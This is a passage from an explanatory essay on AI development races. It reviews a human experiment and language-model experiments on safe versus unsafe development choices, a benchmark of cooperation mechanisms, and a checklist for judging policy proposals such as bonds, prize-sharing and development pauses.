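Developers can also evade the rules at home. If the bond applies only to public release, a developer can use the system internally, where it may be just as dangerous. If the rule applies only to systems above a certain size, the developer can build one just below it or connect several smaller ones. Tan points out that the triggers for a bond or an escrow account cannot work unless others can observe and audit the safety certification. Auditors must also be able to find systems that nobody submitted for certification.

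Prize-sharing has a similar weakness, because the winner may be able to hide part of the prize from its accounts.

### How people played a race

All these calculations assume that players respond to payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied whether people do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

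Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But winners who had made unsafe choices, unlike losers, could lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this grew with the fraction of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

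If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, safety would become an equilibrium at a maximum risk of 51.5%. Unsafe development would stop being one at 92.1%. Applying the tests for greed and fear to the paper's expected payoffs gives the following predictions, shown beside what people did from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Greed | Fear | Trust needed to be safe | Unsafe choices |
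|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.4 | 55.8 | Unsafe regardless | 64% |
| 60% | −10.4 | 21.8 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | −46.8 | 1.4 | 3% | 56% |

At 90%, a player needs hardly any trust in the other to be safe, yet people were unsafe as often as at 60%. This contradicted a prediction that Domingos and Han had registered before collecting the data. Their other registered prediction also failed, as people who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to be unsafe in the race.

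The cutoffs are a simplification, because participants could react to each other. Against someone who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. When Domingos and Han let players copy their rival's last move, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they used. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. But this more realistic model also predicts a large change. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, its main version predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%.

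Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first results had surprised them. People in it were unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe behaviour between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how players reacted to each other after seeing the data, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest is that players tended to copy each other. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the other player had just made one.

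The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. If the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore offers some support for protecting companies that fall behind, but not enough to base a policy on.

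Domingos and Han did not test a remedy; they leave monitoring, commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown to later experiments. The risk in their game resembles a private charge, because it falls only on a winner who was unsafe. Raising that risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, so a designer should be wary of a charge set just above the calculated minimum.

### Language models in the same race

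*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, people 56% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but matching the average did not mean playing like people. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

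The instructions given to a model changed its choices more than anything in the game changed people's choices. Telling a model that it represented a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher could therefore make a remedy look successful or useless by choosing how to word the instructions.

It is also unclear how well models follow such a game. A smaller model, not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

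The researchers also ran races with three to five players. With three players, 16% of GPT-5-nano's choices were unsafe, compared with 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not show the effect of competition alone. This study did not test a remedy either.

### Five mechanisms in 1,535 scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested remedies, but only on language models. They used a model to write 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is a game with two players and two choices, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same decision.

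Each of fifteen models advised both sides of a game on what to choose. Their advice led to the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases overall and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where results ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The researchers then tested six models with one of five mechanisms added to the text of each scenario. The mechanisms let players exchange messages, sign binding contracts, agree on penalties, make side payments, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Without a mechanism, the models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. Contracts raised this rate by 3 percentage points and the mediator raised it by 31, with the other three in between. The models' average gains ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

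Some mechanisms did harm when used in a game they didn't suit. In Chicken, the share of cases in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that had been told the other side would give way often stood firm, which fits the earlier argument that assurances encourage racing in Chicken.

The mediator's success is harder to interpret. Advice alone can be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player still does better by ignoring it. The 31-point gain combines all the games, so part of it may come from models following a trusted figure's advice, which a rival state might not do.

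Wording also affected the results. Models reached the best outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken games when the stories included numerical payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium strategy in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. A mechanism described in words may therefore work in a test by changing how a model interprets the situation, even if it would do little to change a company's incentives.

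### What this can show about firms and states

We cannot infer from these studies how much a charge or a share would slow a real company. The people in the race had two minutes for each decision and £2 at stake. A company's board has weeks, lawyers and far more to lose, so it would probably calculate more carefully, and it would have more ways to avoid a charge. A government has to consider voters, allies and its armed forces, which none of these games include. Results for language models apply to particular versions and instructions, and can go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew two of the fifteen models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs.

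Experiments can find faults in a design. If people misunderstand a remedy or find a way around it in a simple game, the designer can fix it before a government adopts it. Evidence from models is most relevant where companies or governments take advice from similar models.

A small change to Domingos and Han's race would test prize-sharing directly. With a maximum risk of 60%, the loser could receive a quarter of the prize whenever the winner keeps it. By the same calculation as before, a player would then need to be 37% sure that the other would play safe, instead of 68%. If people still made unsafe choices just as often, the calculation would be a poor guide to their behaviour, and a designer would need to give the loser a larger share or try a different remedy. The same race could also test a loss that falls on both players, which the original experiment left out.

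### A checklist for proposals

Four questions cover most of what can go wrong with a proposal:

- What does it change? It should alter the payoff, information or choice that makes the players race. An agreement to share safety research, for example, leaves the prize for arriving first as it was.
- By how much? Compare its size with greed, fear or the planner's threshold, then repeat the calculation with twice the damage and with developers who each think they are safer than their rivals.
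- For whom? List everyone who could deploy, including developers abroad and those a few years behind, and mark the ones the proposal does not bind.
- Who enforces it? The enforcer has to be able to see a breach, impose the penalty and want to do so. Avoiding the rule should cost more than obeying it.

Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one shows how this works. It limits what developers can do, so they cannot simply pay to go faster. If it binds all the leading American companies, none of them loses its place to another. But over four generations of models the waits total eight to twelve months, and an American law would not slow Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts six to twelve months behind. Whoever enforces the rule would also need to see how companies use their models internally, since that is where they would break it.
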